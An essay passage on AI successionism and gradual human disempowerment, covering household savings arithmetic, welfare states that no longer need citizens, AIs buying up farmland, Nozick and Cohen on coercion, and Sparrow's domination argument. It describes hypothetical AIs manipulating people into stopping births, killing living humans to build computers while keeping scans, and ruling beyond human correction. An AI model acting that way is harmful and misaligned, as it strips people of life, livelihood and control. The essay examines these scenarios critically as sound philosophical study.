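People who own enough don't need wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, perhaps below subsistence, but to make most people much richer, with investment returns, rent and government payments replacing their pay. According to the essay, even a small amount of capital would probably secure a comfortable retirement. Barnett and his coauthors wrote it for the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have an interest in an optimistic answer, but the claim depends on arithmetic that anyone can check.

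Consider a household with savings *K* and no other income. The savings earn a yearly return *r*. Living costs start at *c* a year and grow at a rate *g*. At time *t* the savings change by

*dK/dt* = *rK* − *c*·e^(*gt*)

The household can pay its costs for *T* years if its savings are at least the present value of those costs, *c*(1 − e^(−(*r*−*g*)*T*))/(*r* − *g*). This gives three results.

- If *r* is greater than *g*, the present value never exceeds *c*/(*r* − *g*), no matter how many years it covers. Savings of at least that amount last for ever.
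- If *r* equals *g*, the savings last *K*/*c* years.
- If *g* exceeds *r* by an amount *d*, they last ln(1 + *dK*/*c*)/*d* years.

The table assumes savings worth 40 years of living costs at the starting price, which is far more than most households have.

| Return minus growth in living costs | How long the savings last |
|---|---|
| +2.5 points | For ever |
| +1 point | 51 years |
| 0 | 40 years |
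| −5 points | 22 years |
| −10 points | 16 years |
| −20 points | 11 years |

How long a given amount of savings lasts depends only on the difference between the rate of return and the growth rate of living costs. If savings return 30 per cent a year but living costs rise by 35 per cent, a household with savings worth 40 years of costs runs out of money after 22 years. Doubling its savings would extend this only to 32 years. But the same formula can support the optimists, because if returns exceeded the growth in living costs by 50 percentage points, savings worth only two years of costs would last for ever.

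Rising land prices alone could not make living costs grow faster than the best available return forever. If rents always grew faster than the return on other investments, land would be the best investment, and buyers would bid up its price without limit. So a household that earned the best available return should be able to keep up with living costs in the long run, provided it started with enough.

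Most households don't earn the best return. Trammell reports that 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. A cheap house provides shelter but contributes nothing to an economy of robots and data centres. The fastest-growing companies are often private and open only to large investors. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. If rents rose as fast as the value of those firms, and an ordinary saver earned five percentage points less, the saver would be in the 22-year row of the table.

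About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. For them *K* is zero, so even a high return on capital won't help. A person who loses everything today can look for a job and start saving again. Trammell points out that once wages are close to zero, a family that spends its capital can hardly ever recover, and neither can its descendants.

### States that no longer need their citizens

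People without savings would depend on charity or the state. The state could probably afford to support them. Governments now raise most of their money by taxing wages and purchases, and Korinek and Lockwood expect both sources to shrink as AIs take over first the work and then the spending. They propose taxing the AIs' capital. In their simplest model, AIs own all the capital and humans live entirely on the tax. The best tax rate for humans equals the rate at which they discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4 per cent a year. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to tax later. People who owned nothing could therefore become richer as the AI economy grew, if a government collected the tax and passed it on.

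Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep doing so. States have had practical reasons to look after their populations, because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A government that lives on the profits of AI would need none of them. It would resemble a rentier state, whose rulers live on oil or similar income and have less reason to listen to their citizens. Rulers have also had to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated police would remove that worry. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, predicts that governments and companies in this position will stop investing in people, who will then be unable to support themselves.

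Welfare payments could even make the problem worse. If citizens live on a government allowance instead of paying taxes, the government no longer needs their money and can withhold the money they need. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. People who had lost their influence over the economy would rely on the state to protect them just as it was losing its reasons to listen to them.

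Against this, Barnett and colleagues point out that rich countries already spend heavily on people who don't work. Public social spending has grown from single-digit percentages of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent, and much of it goes to the elderly and disabled. If governments looked after only the people who were useful to them, pensions would be hard to explain. But pensioners vote, their children work and pay taxes, and most younger voters expect to grow old. A permanently unemployed population would have only its votes, which would protect it only while governments still respected election results.

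Barnett and colleagues also offer Qatar as an example of what the future could look like. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of its workforce, while its citizens enjoy minimum pensions of more than 5,700 dollars a month. This is good evidence that a state with plenty of income can treat idle citizens well. But the migrants who do nearly all the work are not eligible for most of the benefits. Qataris are protected because the state counts them as its own. Humans could rely on similar protection from a state that they controlled, but gradual disempowerment would weaken that control.

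Trammell thinks democracy could survive the loss of human labour, though not by default. As long as democracy survived, redistribution would in some ways become easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to give them a reason to work. Taxing capital would be harder, since its owners could build their next robot factory in whichever country taxed it least. A country that attracted enough factories might soon outgrow all the others and be able to ignore their objections.

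### Buying up the farmland

In an online discussion, a reader asked Barnett about a case in which AIs broke no laws, but over months or years large numbers of people became unable to provide for themselves. For instance, AIs might buy agricultural land and use it for something else.

Barnett answered that it would be bad if AIs left a large fraction of humanity destitute and dying, and equally bad if humans did. He thought the more important question was whether this was likely if AIs had legal rights, and he thought it was not. He expected automation to create so much wealth that meeting everyone's material needs would probably be very easy. People would live on interest, dividends, sales of assets, welfare, charity, help from relatives, and jobs such as childcare where customers prefer a human.

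The reader was not persuaded. He thought that jobs reserved for humans would employ only a negligible share of the people who need work. He also doubted that a richer economy would produce more of what humans want once they had lost their economic leverage. Above all, he did not want more than 90 per cent of humanity to depend on welfare or charity, because he did not trust political institutions to manage that well.

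The disagreement is mostly about probabilities, and Barnett could be right. World output might grow so much that a tiny fraction of it would feed everyone. But total wealth doesn't determine who gets it, and several of the incomes on his list depend on somebody's continued goodwill. He and his colleagues concede in *Life after work* that people with negligible capital might starve, but call the risk quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". Most people live elsewhere, and Trammell expects poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones after full automation, because they have been doing so by putting cheap labour to better use.

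On the continuation clause, Barnett still offers only a prediction. He does not say that the AIs would have to stop buying farmland if the prediction turned out wrong.

In another discussion Barnett, like Hanson, compared future humans to pensioners. Another reader objected that the comparison works only if humans earn as much on their capital as AIs do, since otherwise AIs would eventually own everything. This overstates the danger, because humans can live on their savings even while their share of all wealth shrinks towards nothing. If AIs earn 30 per cent a year, humans earn 10 and living costs grow at 5, a household with savings worth 20 years of costs can live on them for ever. The gap in returns becomes dangerous when AIs spend their growing wealth on things humans need to live, because living costs then rise with that wealth.

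### The monkeys who own index funds

In a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one co-author offered an analogy. Monkeys live in a large, valuable forest beside a human city. Some have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, but other people and organisations care mainly about their own growth, and the representatives gradually become a small constituency with little power. Governments and companies keep bidding for the forest land or taxing it. Some monkeys own index funds, which hold shares in many companies, but even they eventually have to sell, and then "go broke from rent".

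The analogy is meant to show that even if everyone had an AI that faithfully served their interests, people might still be unable to act together to protect the forest. The analogy's author was not certain of this.

A landowner without debts can turn down any offer, however large, but a tax on land values could force a sale. If the tax is 1 per cent, the owner of a homestead worth 100,000 dollars owes 1,000 dollars a year. If AI companies would pay ten million dollars for the site, the tax rises to 100,000 dollars a year, which an owner who lives by growing vegetables cannot pay. Economists have long favoured taxes on unimproved land because landowners cannot respond by producing less of it, and Korinek and Lockwood expect such taxes to become more useful as wages decline. The revenue could support people who own nothing, but unless the tax exempted homes, it would drive out people who own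 little besides their home.

Owners might also need cash for medicine, electricity or a mortgage. Or their neighbours might sell first. When most of a valley has become a solar farm, too few people are left to support the shop, the school and the bus, and the remaining family may have to leave even though nobody has tried to take their house.

Selling should not in itself make anyone poor. Suppose land earns a rent *c* that grows at *g*, and other investments pay *r*. The land is then worth *c*/(*r* − *g*), which is the amount that lasts for ever in the savings model. A monkey that sold its tree for that price, invested the money at *r* and rented the tree back could stay there indefinitely. It would go broke only if it earned less than *r*, spent some of the money on something else, had to pay tax on it, or sold too cheaply. Selling too cheaply may be the most likely mistake. A human owner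 who gets three times last year's price will feel rich, while an AI buyer may already expect the land to be worth a hundred times as much within ten years.

### Whether anyone is coerced

A delivery driver called Marek loses his job to robots. When his lease ends, his landlord sells the building to an AI company that wants the site. He can't afford to live anywhere nearby, and after three years his savings run out. A different company then offers to upload him for free. He accepts, because he would otherwise starve.

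The employer, the landlord and both companies had a legal right to do what they did, so Marek uploads voluntarily on Nozick's account of voluntary choice. His choice is not voluntary on Olsaretti's account, but that doesn't mean anyone coerced him. If the second company had never called, Marek would have starved without making any choice for either account to assess.

A successionist might say that Marek could have avoided this by buying shares in time or by retraining as a childminder. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed this kind of reply in a 1983 essay on whether workers are forced to sell their labour. He imagined ten people in a locked room with a single key. Any of them can pick up the key, open the door and leave, but the door then shuts permanently behind that person. Each is free to leave as long as the others don't try, but the group is not free, because at least nine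 have to stay. Cohen thought workers were in a similar position, because any one of them might manage to open a shop but they could not all do so.

Childminding fits Cohen's example well. Marek might have found a family that wanted a human, but if every driver, clerk and cook had tried, most would have found no work and the rest would have earned very little. So the fact that each person could have escaped doesn't show that they all could have. Shares fit the example less well, because one person buying shares doesn't stop others from doing the same. Millions more people could have owned part of the AI economy if they had started early. This reply has some force against people who could have saved and didn't, but none against those who never had anything to save.

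Like the people in Cohen's locked room, people who are outcompeted are held back by force. If Marek walked into an unused corner of what used to be a wheat field and planted potatoes, the police or a security robot would remove him. Cohen stressed elsewhere that property restricts the freedom of everyone who doesn't own it. A peaceful transition still depends on force, although nobody has to use it while hungry people keep off other people's land. Defenders of property will answer that a shop doesn't wrong a thief by stopping him, which is true if the shop really owns the goods. The dispute is therefore about whether an AI company's title to land holds against somebody who will starve without access to it.

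John Locke set a limit on such titles in the seventeenth century. People could make unowned land their own by working on it, but only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick, a firm defender of property, adopted a weaker version of this Lockean proviso, in which owning something must not leave other people worse off than if it had remained free for anyone to use. Under this rule, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. The owner of one water hole among several may not do so either if all the others dry up.

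Nozick applied the proviso to later purchases as well as to the first owner. People may not buy so much of a resource that others fall below the baseline, even if every seller was willing. This covers the farmland case almost exactly. A successionist who takes Nozick's view of property must accept that AIs that bought every field lawfully and honestly would still have no right to keep hungry people out.

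How much this protects Marek depends on the baseline. The table uses invented yearly incomes to compare two outcomes, one where he ends up living on an allowance of 12,000 dollars and one where he ends up with nothing.

| Baseline | Income on that baseline | Verdict if he gets 12,000 | Verdict if he gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law entitled him to when his job and lease ended | 0 | No worse off | No worse off |
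| What he could get from land that nobody owned (Nozick) | 3,000 | No worse off | Worse off |
| What he needs to go on living as a human | 15,000 | Worse off | Worse off |
| What he earned before AI | 30,000 | Worse off | Worse off |
| An equal share of what the world's land now earns | 100,000 | Worse off | Worse off |

The facts are the same in every row. Under the legal baseline, nobody wrongs Marek even if he starves, but using that baseline to defend the law would be circular. Under Nozick's baseline, letting him starve would wrong him, but very little would be enough to meet the requirement. Cohen thought this baseline far too low because it compares Marek's position only with a world where nobody owns the land. It leaves out worlds where he owned some of it, or where everyone owned it together and he had a say in its use.

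A humanist would most naturally compare Marek's life now with his life before AI. Successionists may call this nostalgic, since no earlier worker had a right to keep his income when a better machine came along. But Restrepo's argument about a zone without AI gives the comparison some support. With enough land, energy and equipment, people could go on living as they used to without help from AIs. If they no longer can, it is largely because others now hold the resources they would need.

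On most accounts, nobody has coerced Marek, so a rule that only forbids coercion would not protect him. He can still have a claim against the new owners for some of the land or for an income instead. No single purchase ruined him, so he cannot bring that claim against one company. The owners would have to meet it together, as with waste heat.

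## What it means for humans to continue

The continuation clause protects humans who wish to go on living as humans. Those words allow at least four readings, each adding to the one before, and what the new owners of the land owe Marek depends on which one applies. If the clause only lets him live out his days, an allowance until he dies would satisfy it. If it also covers his grandchildren, or the town where he grew up, the owners have to set aside far more, and for much longer.

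1. The lifetime reading: People alive now may finish their lives as humans.
2. The family reading: They may also have children, who inherit the same protection.
3. The community reading: Human communities also keep their land, language and institutions.
4. The self-government reading: A human people also goes on making its own laws.

The lifetime reading requires food, shelter, medicine and safety for about 120 years, and this takes fewer resources as people die. Shiller could accept it, because it only briefly delays the creatures he considers better. It also fits Moravec's forecast of a comfortable retirement that does not last. But the administration that emptied the river valley could accept it too, even though that administration forbade the inhabitants to have children. For many people, having children is a large part of human life, so the lifetime reading leaves out something the clause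 seems to promise.

Under the family reading, protection has no end date and the number of people protected can grow. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year becomes about 21,000 times larger in a thousand years, so nobody could promise every descendant a plot of land. The protectors could guarantee humans a fixed total and let them decide how many people share it, or they could guarantee each person a minimum and limit births. A fixed total seems better, because a limit on births would give AIs a say in who may have children. Barnett could accept the family reading at least as a permission, since humans and AIs go on living together in his scenario of peaceful disempowerment. Shiller could not accept it, because he wants the resources for his artificial creatures.

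The community reading covers things that nobody can have alone. Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of Eyak, an Alaskan language, died in 2008. In her final years she was free to speak it, but nobody could answer her fluently. Keeping a language alive takes schools and neighbours, and often a place where its speakers are the majority. Sutton might welcome such communities as long as they did not expect everything to go their way, but Verdon would find it harder to leave a thinly settled valley to them.

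Under the self-government reading, humans need courts and police that answer to them, and the power to refuse an AI's decisions inside some territory, but they do not need to control anything outside it. Supporters of control succession could therefore accept self-government for a province, or even for the Earth, while AIs controlled the wider future. Page could not accept this, if the account of his views is right, because people who may not restrain digital minds cannot keep them out. If AIs could move in and vote, they might outnumber the human residents within a week, so only humans could be allowed to vote there. A believer in substrate neutrality would find that hard to accept, though countries already refuse the vote to most foreigners who live in them.

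### Whose wish counts

People who leave a human community need some period in which they can return, and somebody has to keep their place for them, because people change their minds about how they want to live. In 1961 a volcanic eruption drove the whole population of Tristan da Cunha, about 260 people, from their island in the South Atlantic to England. They found jobs, electricity and television there, but the following year they voted 148 to 5 to go home, and most of them did. They could not have done so if Britain had given the island to somebody else in the meantime.

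Uploading that destroys the body makes this much harder. A person can put off uploading for a year and still do it, but may never be able to undo it. So it makes sense to treat staying human as the default. Anyone who has not decided, or cannot decide, such as a baby or a person with severe dementia, should count as wishing to continue. A waiting period before uploading would also be a small burden for someone who expects to live thousands of years afterwards, unless she is dying.

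Children born to people who stay did not choose to be born there. The United States Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* in 1972, when it let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade to protect their religious way of life. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the court had not asked most of the children, some of whom might have wanted to become pianists or astronauts. Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future, and that parents violate it by closing off important choices before their children are old enough to make them.

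On Feinberg's view, children in a human community should learn what uploading is and be free to choose it as adults. Parents should not upload a small child, because that closes off far more of her options than raising her as a human does. A successionist might answer that parents who keep a child human also risk her dying in an accident at twelve and losing a very long digital life. That risk is real, but if she reaches adulthood she can still choose either life.

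Nobody can ask future people anything. Some possible people will never exist, and it is hard to see how they could have a claim to be born. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in 2017 that failing to create people wrongs none of them, so causing human extinction can be wrong only because of what it does to people who do exist. Other future people will be born if humans go on having children, and they will need somewhere to live. If one generation sold all the remaining human land and spent the money, its children would inherit neither the land nor the money.

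Under the family reading, therefore, people must not be able to sign away their descendants' protection along with their own. A trust could prevent this by letting each generation use the land but not sell it. However, Derek Parfit pointed out that large choices change who meets whom and so which children are born. A child of the generation that sold might not have existed without the sale, in which case she could hardly say the sale made her worse off. She could still complain that her parents had no right to give away something due to her. The trust would also prevent living people from selling land when they badly needed the money.

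### How few people are enough

Even with perfect legal protection, a human population could become too small to last. Conservation biologists use the term "minimum viable population" for the smallest population that has a good chance of lasting. Mark Shaffer, who helped establish the idea, suggested in 1981 that a "good chance" could mean a 99 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years.

One danger is inbreeding. Biologists measure it with the effective population size, *N*, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. Such a population loses a fraction 1/(2*N*) of its variation each generation, so after *t* generations it keeps a fraction (1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t* of it.

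| Effective population | Variation left after 10 generations | Variation left after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 99% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed that a species needs an effective population of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and 500 to stay adaptable in the long run. Richard Frankham and two colleagues argued in 2014 that both numbers should be at least doubled. The actual population has to be larger than the effective one, because children, old people and childless adults do not count toward it.

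Fires, epidemics and bad luck with births also threaten small populations. A 2007 review by Lochran Traill and colleagues collected estimates of the minimum viable population for 212 species. The estimates tried to account for these risks, and their median was 4,169 individuals. Other ecologists have objected that the estimates vary too much, even within one species, for any single number to be reliable.

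The best-known estimates of how many people a population needs to survive come from research on voyages to other stars. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 40,000 travellers for a journey of about 150 years. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a voyage of 6,300 years and found that 98 could be enough, but their travellers follow strict rules about who may have children, with whom and how many. People living under such rules would survive, but hardly with the way of life that the continuation clause is supposed to protect.

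Tristan da Cunha is an example of a small population without such rules. About 240 people live there today, mostly descended from some fifteen early settlers. Roughly half have asthma, which geneticists trace to a few of those founders. The community has lasted two centuries, with ships bringing supplies and the occasional newcomer.

Genetics sets only a lower limit on the population. Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has a parliament and a seat at the United Nations, so a population smaller than Smith's can govern itself. But Tuvalu imports its fuel and most of its manufactured goods. Making modern medicines and computers takes many millions of specialists, so forty thousand humans surrounded by an AI economy would have to live simply or buy what they needed from AIs. If they depended on AIs for insulin, their parliament could risk losing the supply by refusing an AI's demands. The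 self-government reading therefore requires either far more people than the family reading or a supplier that cannot use their dependence as leverage.

### When people stop having children

If the imaginary AI with good arguments against having children persuades everyone, nobody will want children any more, so the AI will not have broken the continuation clause on the lifetime or family reading. It will not have broken the clause on the community reading either, if that reading protects a community's ability to carry on. If the community reading instead guarantees that communities will carry on whatever their members want, someone would have to force people to have children. A humanist who thinks extinction would be terrible even if everyone chose it needs a principle beyond the continuation clause.

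No argument has ever convinced eight billion people of anything. If an AI persuaded everyone not to have children, that would be fairly strong evidence that it had used something besides good reasons, and manipulation would be the likelier explanation. If it persuaded 99.999 per cent of people, about 82,000 would still want children. That is twice Smith's number, although they would be scattered around the world and would need help to find one another.

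People could also change their minds for about 45 years after the last birth, while some women would still be young enough to have a child, and frozen eggs or embryos could extend that period. An agreement between the camps could require an opposing AI to keep arguing for having children until that period ends.

In a more ordinary version, births dwindle without anyone arguing for it, because people find artificial friends and lovers easier to live with than humans. A man who still wanted a family might be unable to find a partner, but nobody would have wronged him, since everyone he might have married had a right to prefer a machine. The family reading cannot entitle him to a wife, but it could entitle him to donated eggs, a surrogate if one were willing, and a home large enough for a child.

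South Korea's fertility rate in 2024 was about 0.75 children per woman. A stable population needs about 2.1, so each generation there is on course to be 36 per cent as large as the one before. If the whole world had the same fertility rate, the population would fall from 8.2 billion to fewer than 40,000 in about twelve generations, or some 360 years.

But people differ in how much they want children, and this changes the result. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a community in which women have 4.2 children on average, twice the replacement rate. After ten generations, or about 300 years, everyone else would have shrunk to fewer than 300,000, while those communities would have grown from 8.2 million people to more than 8 billion. Because they raise twice as many children as they need to replace themselves, almost half of each generation could leave to live with machines without the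 communities shrinking. So a right for children to leave does not have to threaten human survival.

These figures assume that habits stay the same for 300 years. That is unlikely, since artificial companions would presumably improve and win over some of the people who had resisted them. The growing communities would also need land. If AIs took over land as the people living there died out, these communities' descendants would have nowhere to expand. If the human share of land shrank with the human population, a temporary fall in births would become permanent. Successionists could reasonably object to leaving half a continent empty for people who might never be born, but they might agree to reserve it for a century or two, or to use it only in ways they could reverse.

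### Humans as stored data

An AI trying to keep a promise to humanity with as few resources as possible could store people as information. Vladimir Nesov's post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that AIs with even a slight regard for humanity would probably let it survive, and live well, on a tiny share of the universe's resources. Nesov compares this to how people might treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if saving it were safe and took few resources. But he defines "the future of humanity" as whatever develops from present civilisation, which in the distant future may include no biological humans.

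One commenter worried that a superintelligence might want to turn all living matter on Earth into computers before helping anybody. Nesov apparently replied that an AI might do so and still preserve humanity in his sense. It could scan everyone first, then run the scans or build new bodies when this became more convenient. The AI would have reason to hurry because the expansion of the universe would carry about one galaxy out of its reach for every few years of delay. An AI that wanted to use fewer resources could skip the scans. It could later recreate humans from genetic data, restore their culture from internet archives, and have AIs pretend to be the first human society so that the new humans had somebody to grow up with. According to the reply, this "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity".

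The no-killing clause already forbids that second plan, which also fails every reading of the continuation clause because nobody now alive would live out their life or have a child. The new people would be *Homo sapiens*, and once they existed they would deserve protection like anyone else, but their existence would do nothing for the people killed to make room for computers. No community would have continued either, even if actors taught the new children Portuguese a thousand years after its last speaker died.

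Scans are harder to judge because the people might come back. If uploading preserves a person, a stored scan could be like a patient under anaesthetic. In the same discussion, a commenter sceptical about freezing brains said that a restored copy would be more like a twin brother who had split off late, and that only his own first-person experience mattered to him. The two camps do not need to settle whether a restored copy is the same person, because a scan that nobody runs has no experiences, raises no children and governs nothing. A person who exists only as a stored scan is therefore not living as a human, even if she might do so later.

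Another weakness of the reply is that whoever stores the scans decides when running them is "convenient", and can always find a better use for the computers this century. Stored people cannot complain, vote, go on strike or notice that time is passing. An AI might sincerely promise to revive everyone in ten thousand years, but it would have taken away every means humans had of holding it to that promise. But the continuation clause need not stop someone from being stored if she asks for it, perhaps because she is dying and has no other hope.

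### What surveys have asked

Several years before anyone spoke of AI successionism, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people mind the end of humanity itself or mainly the deaths that would cause it. Adapting a thought experiment by Parfit, they randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups and asked each participant to rank three outcomes. The control group's outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone.

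Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and a catastrophe that kills everyone as worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent of people dying or the one between 80 per cent and 100 per cent dying. A person who counts deaths should choose the first, which is four times as large, and a person who cares most about losing humanity's whole future should choose the second. Only 50 of 213 participants (23 per cent) chose the second.

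Another group considered a catastrophe that killed nobody but left either 80 per cent of people or all of them unable to have children. In this group, 97 of 208 participants (47 per cent) thought the second difference was greater. When Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States, 44 of 153 participants (29 per cent) in the sterilisation group chose the second difference, compared with 27 of 144 (19 per cent) in the control group. This gap was smaller than in the original experiment and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*P* = 0.059).

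The researchers concluded that people think first of the victims and pay more attention to the lost future when nobody dies. That fits the British numbers well and the American ones less well. Yet even in the sterilisation groups, most people still thought the first difference was greater. Perhaps they were thinking of the billions who would lose the chance to have children, four-fifths of whom lose it at the first step. If so, they were troubled mainly by the loss of what the family reading protects, and less by the end of the species. The experiment cannot confirm this. It also provides little evidence about a voluntary ending, because the catastrophe sterilised people without their consent.

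Another group read that survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The share who chose the second difference rose to 77 per cent in Britain and 67 per cent in the United States. That future was populated by humans, and no group read about AIs inheriting one. The researchers also put the original question to people who considered reducing extinction risk their most important cause, and 24 of 28 chose the second difference. People who argue about succession for a living may therefore care much more about humanity's long future than the public does.

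More recent results are consistent with this. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of Americans in 2022 and 2024 and of Chinese participants in 2023. In all three, 66 to 70 per cent said that extinction within a century would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent that it would be good, and the rest that it would be neither. Participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average considered both bad. The samples were small (143 to 251 people each), and most participants imagined a violent catastrophe when they answered.

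In *Building an unpopular world* (2026), Teslo published a Blue Rose Research poll that asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures in which AI goes well. Sixty-eight per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. These results suggest that most Americans want more than the family reading, and many want more than local self-government. But the wording of such questions matters a great deal. ITIF, a think tank that favours new technology, accused an earlier Blue Rose survey in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) of leading with an alarming result about superintelligence while burying a nearly even split between optimists (44 per cent) and pessimists (41 per cent) about AI's future.

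People also worry about replacement. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that respondents rated extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power highest among reasons against developing advanced AI. The institute campaigns for limits on AI. Its *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) describes a weighted sample of 2,000 adults, a reasonable size for a national poll.

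Nobody seems to have asked the public about a peaceful or voluntary replacement. Researchers could easily do so by adding a version of the sterilisation question in which people freely choose not to have children and happy digital minds live on after them.

### What the living lose if nobody follows

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that an ending without violence would still harm the people who lived through it. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no baby has been born for 25 years. Nobody dies early, but Scheffler thinks much of what people do would come to seem pointless to them.

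Long-term projects would most clearly lose their point if nobody came after us. A scientist who hopes to cure a cancer in fifty years would have no patients. Historians and composers might also lose heart, because they add to traditions that they expect others to carry on. Scheffler suggests, more cautiously, that even reading novels or enjoying a good meal might feel hollow. We find things worth doing even though we know that we will die, but we might not if we knew that nobody would come after us. He concludes that in some ways the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own.

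Critics think Scheffler goes too far. Susan Wolf pointed out, in a reply printed in the same book, that humanity will die out eventually anyway, and few people find their work pointless for that reason. Mark Johnston compared Scheffler's picture to a Ponzi scheme, because if each generation's life gets its value from the next, then the last generation's life has none, and neither does anyone else's. Harry Frankfurt, in another reply, thought that music and friendship would keep their value. These objections seem right about meals and friendship, but they are much less convincing about the cancer researcher, whose work depends on patients who will never be born.

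If Scheffler is even partly right, the lifetime reading undermines itself. Under it, people may finish their lives as humans, but if it also lets someone prevent all further births, many of them will lose the projects central to those lives. A successionist could answer that AIs will carry on the projects. AIs could certainly continue mathematics, and they might love our music, but they would have no use for a cure for leukaemia or a better way to teach six-year-olds to read.

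A small human remnant would restore some of the point of people's projects. Among forty thousand people, a hundred or so would still get cancer each year, so the researcher's work would help somebody. But a Slovenian poet gains little if the only humans left are Amish farmers in Ohio, and a nurse who has spent thirty years building up a hospital in Lagos wants it to go on treating people in Lagos. Most people's projects belong to a particular place, language or profession, and a remnant can continue only its own. Languages and towns already die out when people freely move away, usually without anyone wronging the last residents, so Scheffler's argument cannot show that every community has a right to last. But it does give the living a reason to want many communities to survive, including some of their own.

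## Why humanists find the minimum too weak

If AIs took control of the solar system and kept all three clauses for ten thousand years, humans would have the Earth and would raise children, run hospitals and elect a parliament there. But they could not stop the AIs from ending the arrangement, and everything beyond the Earth would belong to the AIs permanently.

Barnett would probably count this as a success, but many humanists would count it as a defeat. Some object that people there live at somebody else's mercy, others that humanity has lost nearly all of its future, and others that humans had every right to keep running the world.

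### Living at another's mercy

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned that if computers got control, humans would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. With luck, he said, they might keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that humans kept as pets would be slaves, however well they were treated.

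Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived the old republican idea that people are free only if nobody could stop them at will from doing what they want. The more familiar view requires only that nobody actually stops them. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold.

1. The first party is able to interfere with the second.
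2. Its power to do so is arbitrary.
3. The interference would affect choices that the second party could otherwise make for itself.

Power is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces its holder to take account of other people's interests as those people see them. Pettit gives the example of a rider who lets the reins go slack. The horse wanders where it likes, but the rider can pull it back at any moment, so the horse isn't free.

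Applied to the shared minimum, the argument runs as follows.

1. We should want to be free, which means that nobody dominates us.
2. A more powerful party dominates us unless we can contest its decisions and, if necessary, stop it.
3. Humans could not stop a superintelligent AI.
4. So humans under such an AI would be unfree, even if it kept every clause.
5. An agreement that leaves humanity unfree is not good enough.

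Sparrow defends the second premise with the case of a benevolent dictator, who interferes only when it is good for people but is still a dictator. A government has to justify itself to its citizens, who can remove it if it fails to convince them. A friendly AI might consult us about everything, but it could still ignore our answers. Sparrow thinks even a guarantee that the AI will never want to harm us would not be enough, because it could still harm us if it did want to.

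Domination can also affect people's behaviour when nobody interferes. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects humans to fail it with a superintelligence, much as an employee does with a boss who can sack her on a whim. In the imagined world, the human parliament might drop a bill because its members worried about how the AIs would react, even though the AIs had never threatened anyone.

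Constitutional limits might answer the third premise. A modern state could crush any one of its citizens, yet Pettit thinks a well-ordered democracy leaves people free because they can challenge what it does. Power could also be divided among many AI systems able to stop one another, with courts where humans could bring complaints. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* describes a similar aim, a balance of power in which no small group of actors can dominate the rest.

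The difficulty is that humans would need to hold some of the checks themselves. If only AIs could restrain other AIs, humans would have protection but no control. Medieval peasants were often safer when a king could restrain the local baron, but they still had masters. Humans might keep control of something the AIs need, such as part of their power supply. Sparrow doubts that any such limit would hold against a mind much cleverer than ours. That seems right for an AI far beyond us, but less so for one only somewhat ahead, so constitutional limits look more promising if AI capabilities are also limited.

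Nesov gives a different answer in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. The laws of physics govern everything humans do, yet nobody thinks that physics coerces them. A superintelligence whose aims included non-coercion could similarly govern the world while people's decisions remained their own. A republican would reply that a superintelligence, unlike physics, could decide to govern differently.

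Sutton answers that most people already have very little say. He told Patel that they have no influence over who controls atom bombs, and that even as a citizen he often feels that nation states are out of control. This is a fair point, and someone living under a brutal dictator would be much better off under an AI that kept the shared minimum. But people sometimes overthrow dictators, as Romanians did in 1989, and every dictator eventually dies. An AI that nobody could overthrow might rule forever. Even if most people lack freedom now, that is a poor reason to make their condition permanent.

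Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, instead rejects the premise that we should want complete freedom from domination. Luck imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that plans to use advanced AI to attack every alien civilisation. In one version, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or subjugate all other sentient life. In another, the AI can overrule humans and stops the attack. The second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates humans in it. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could step in when it was right to. Parents have this kind of power over their children, and anyone who hopes that God exists seems willing to live under it.

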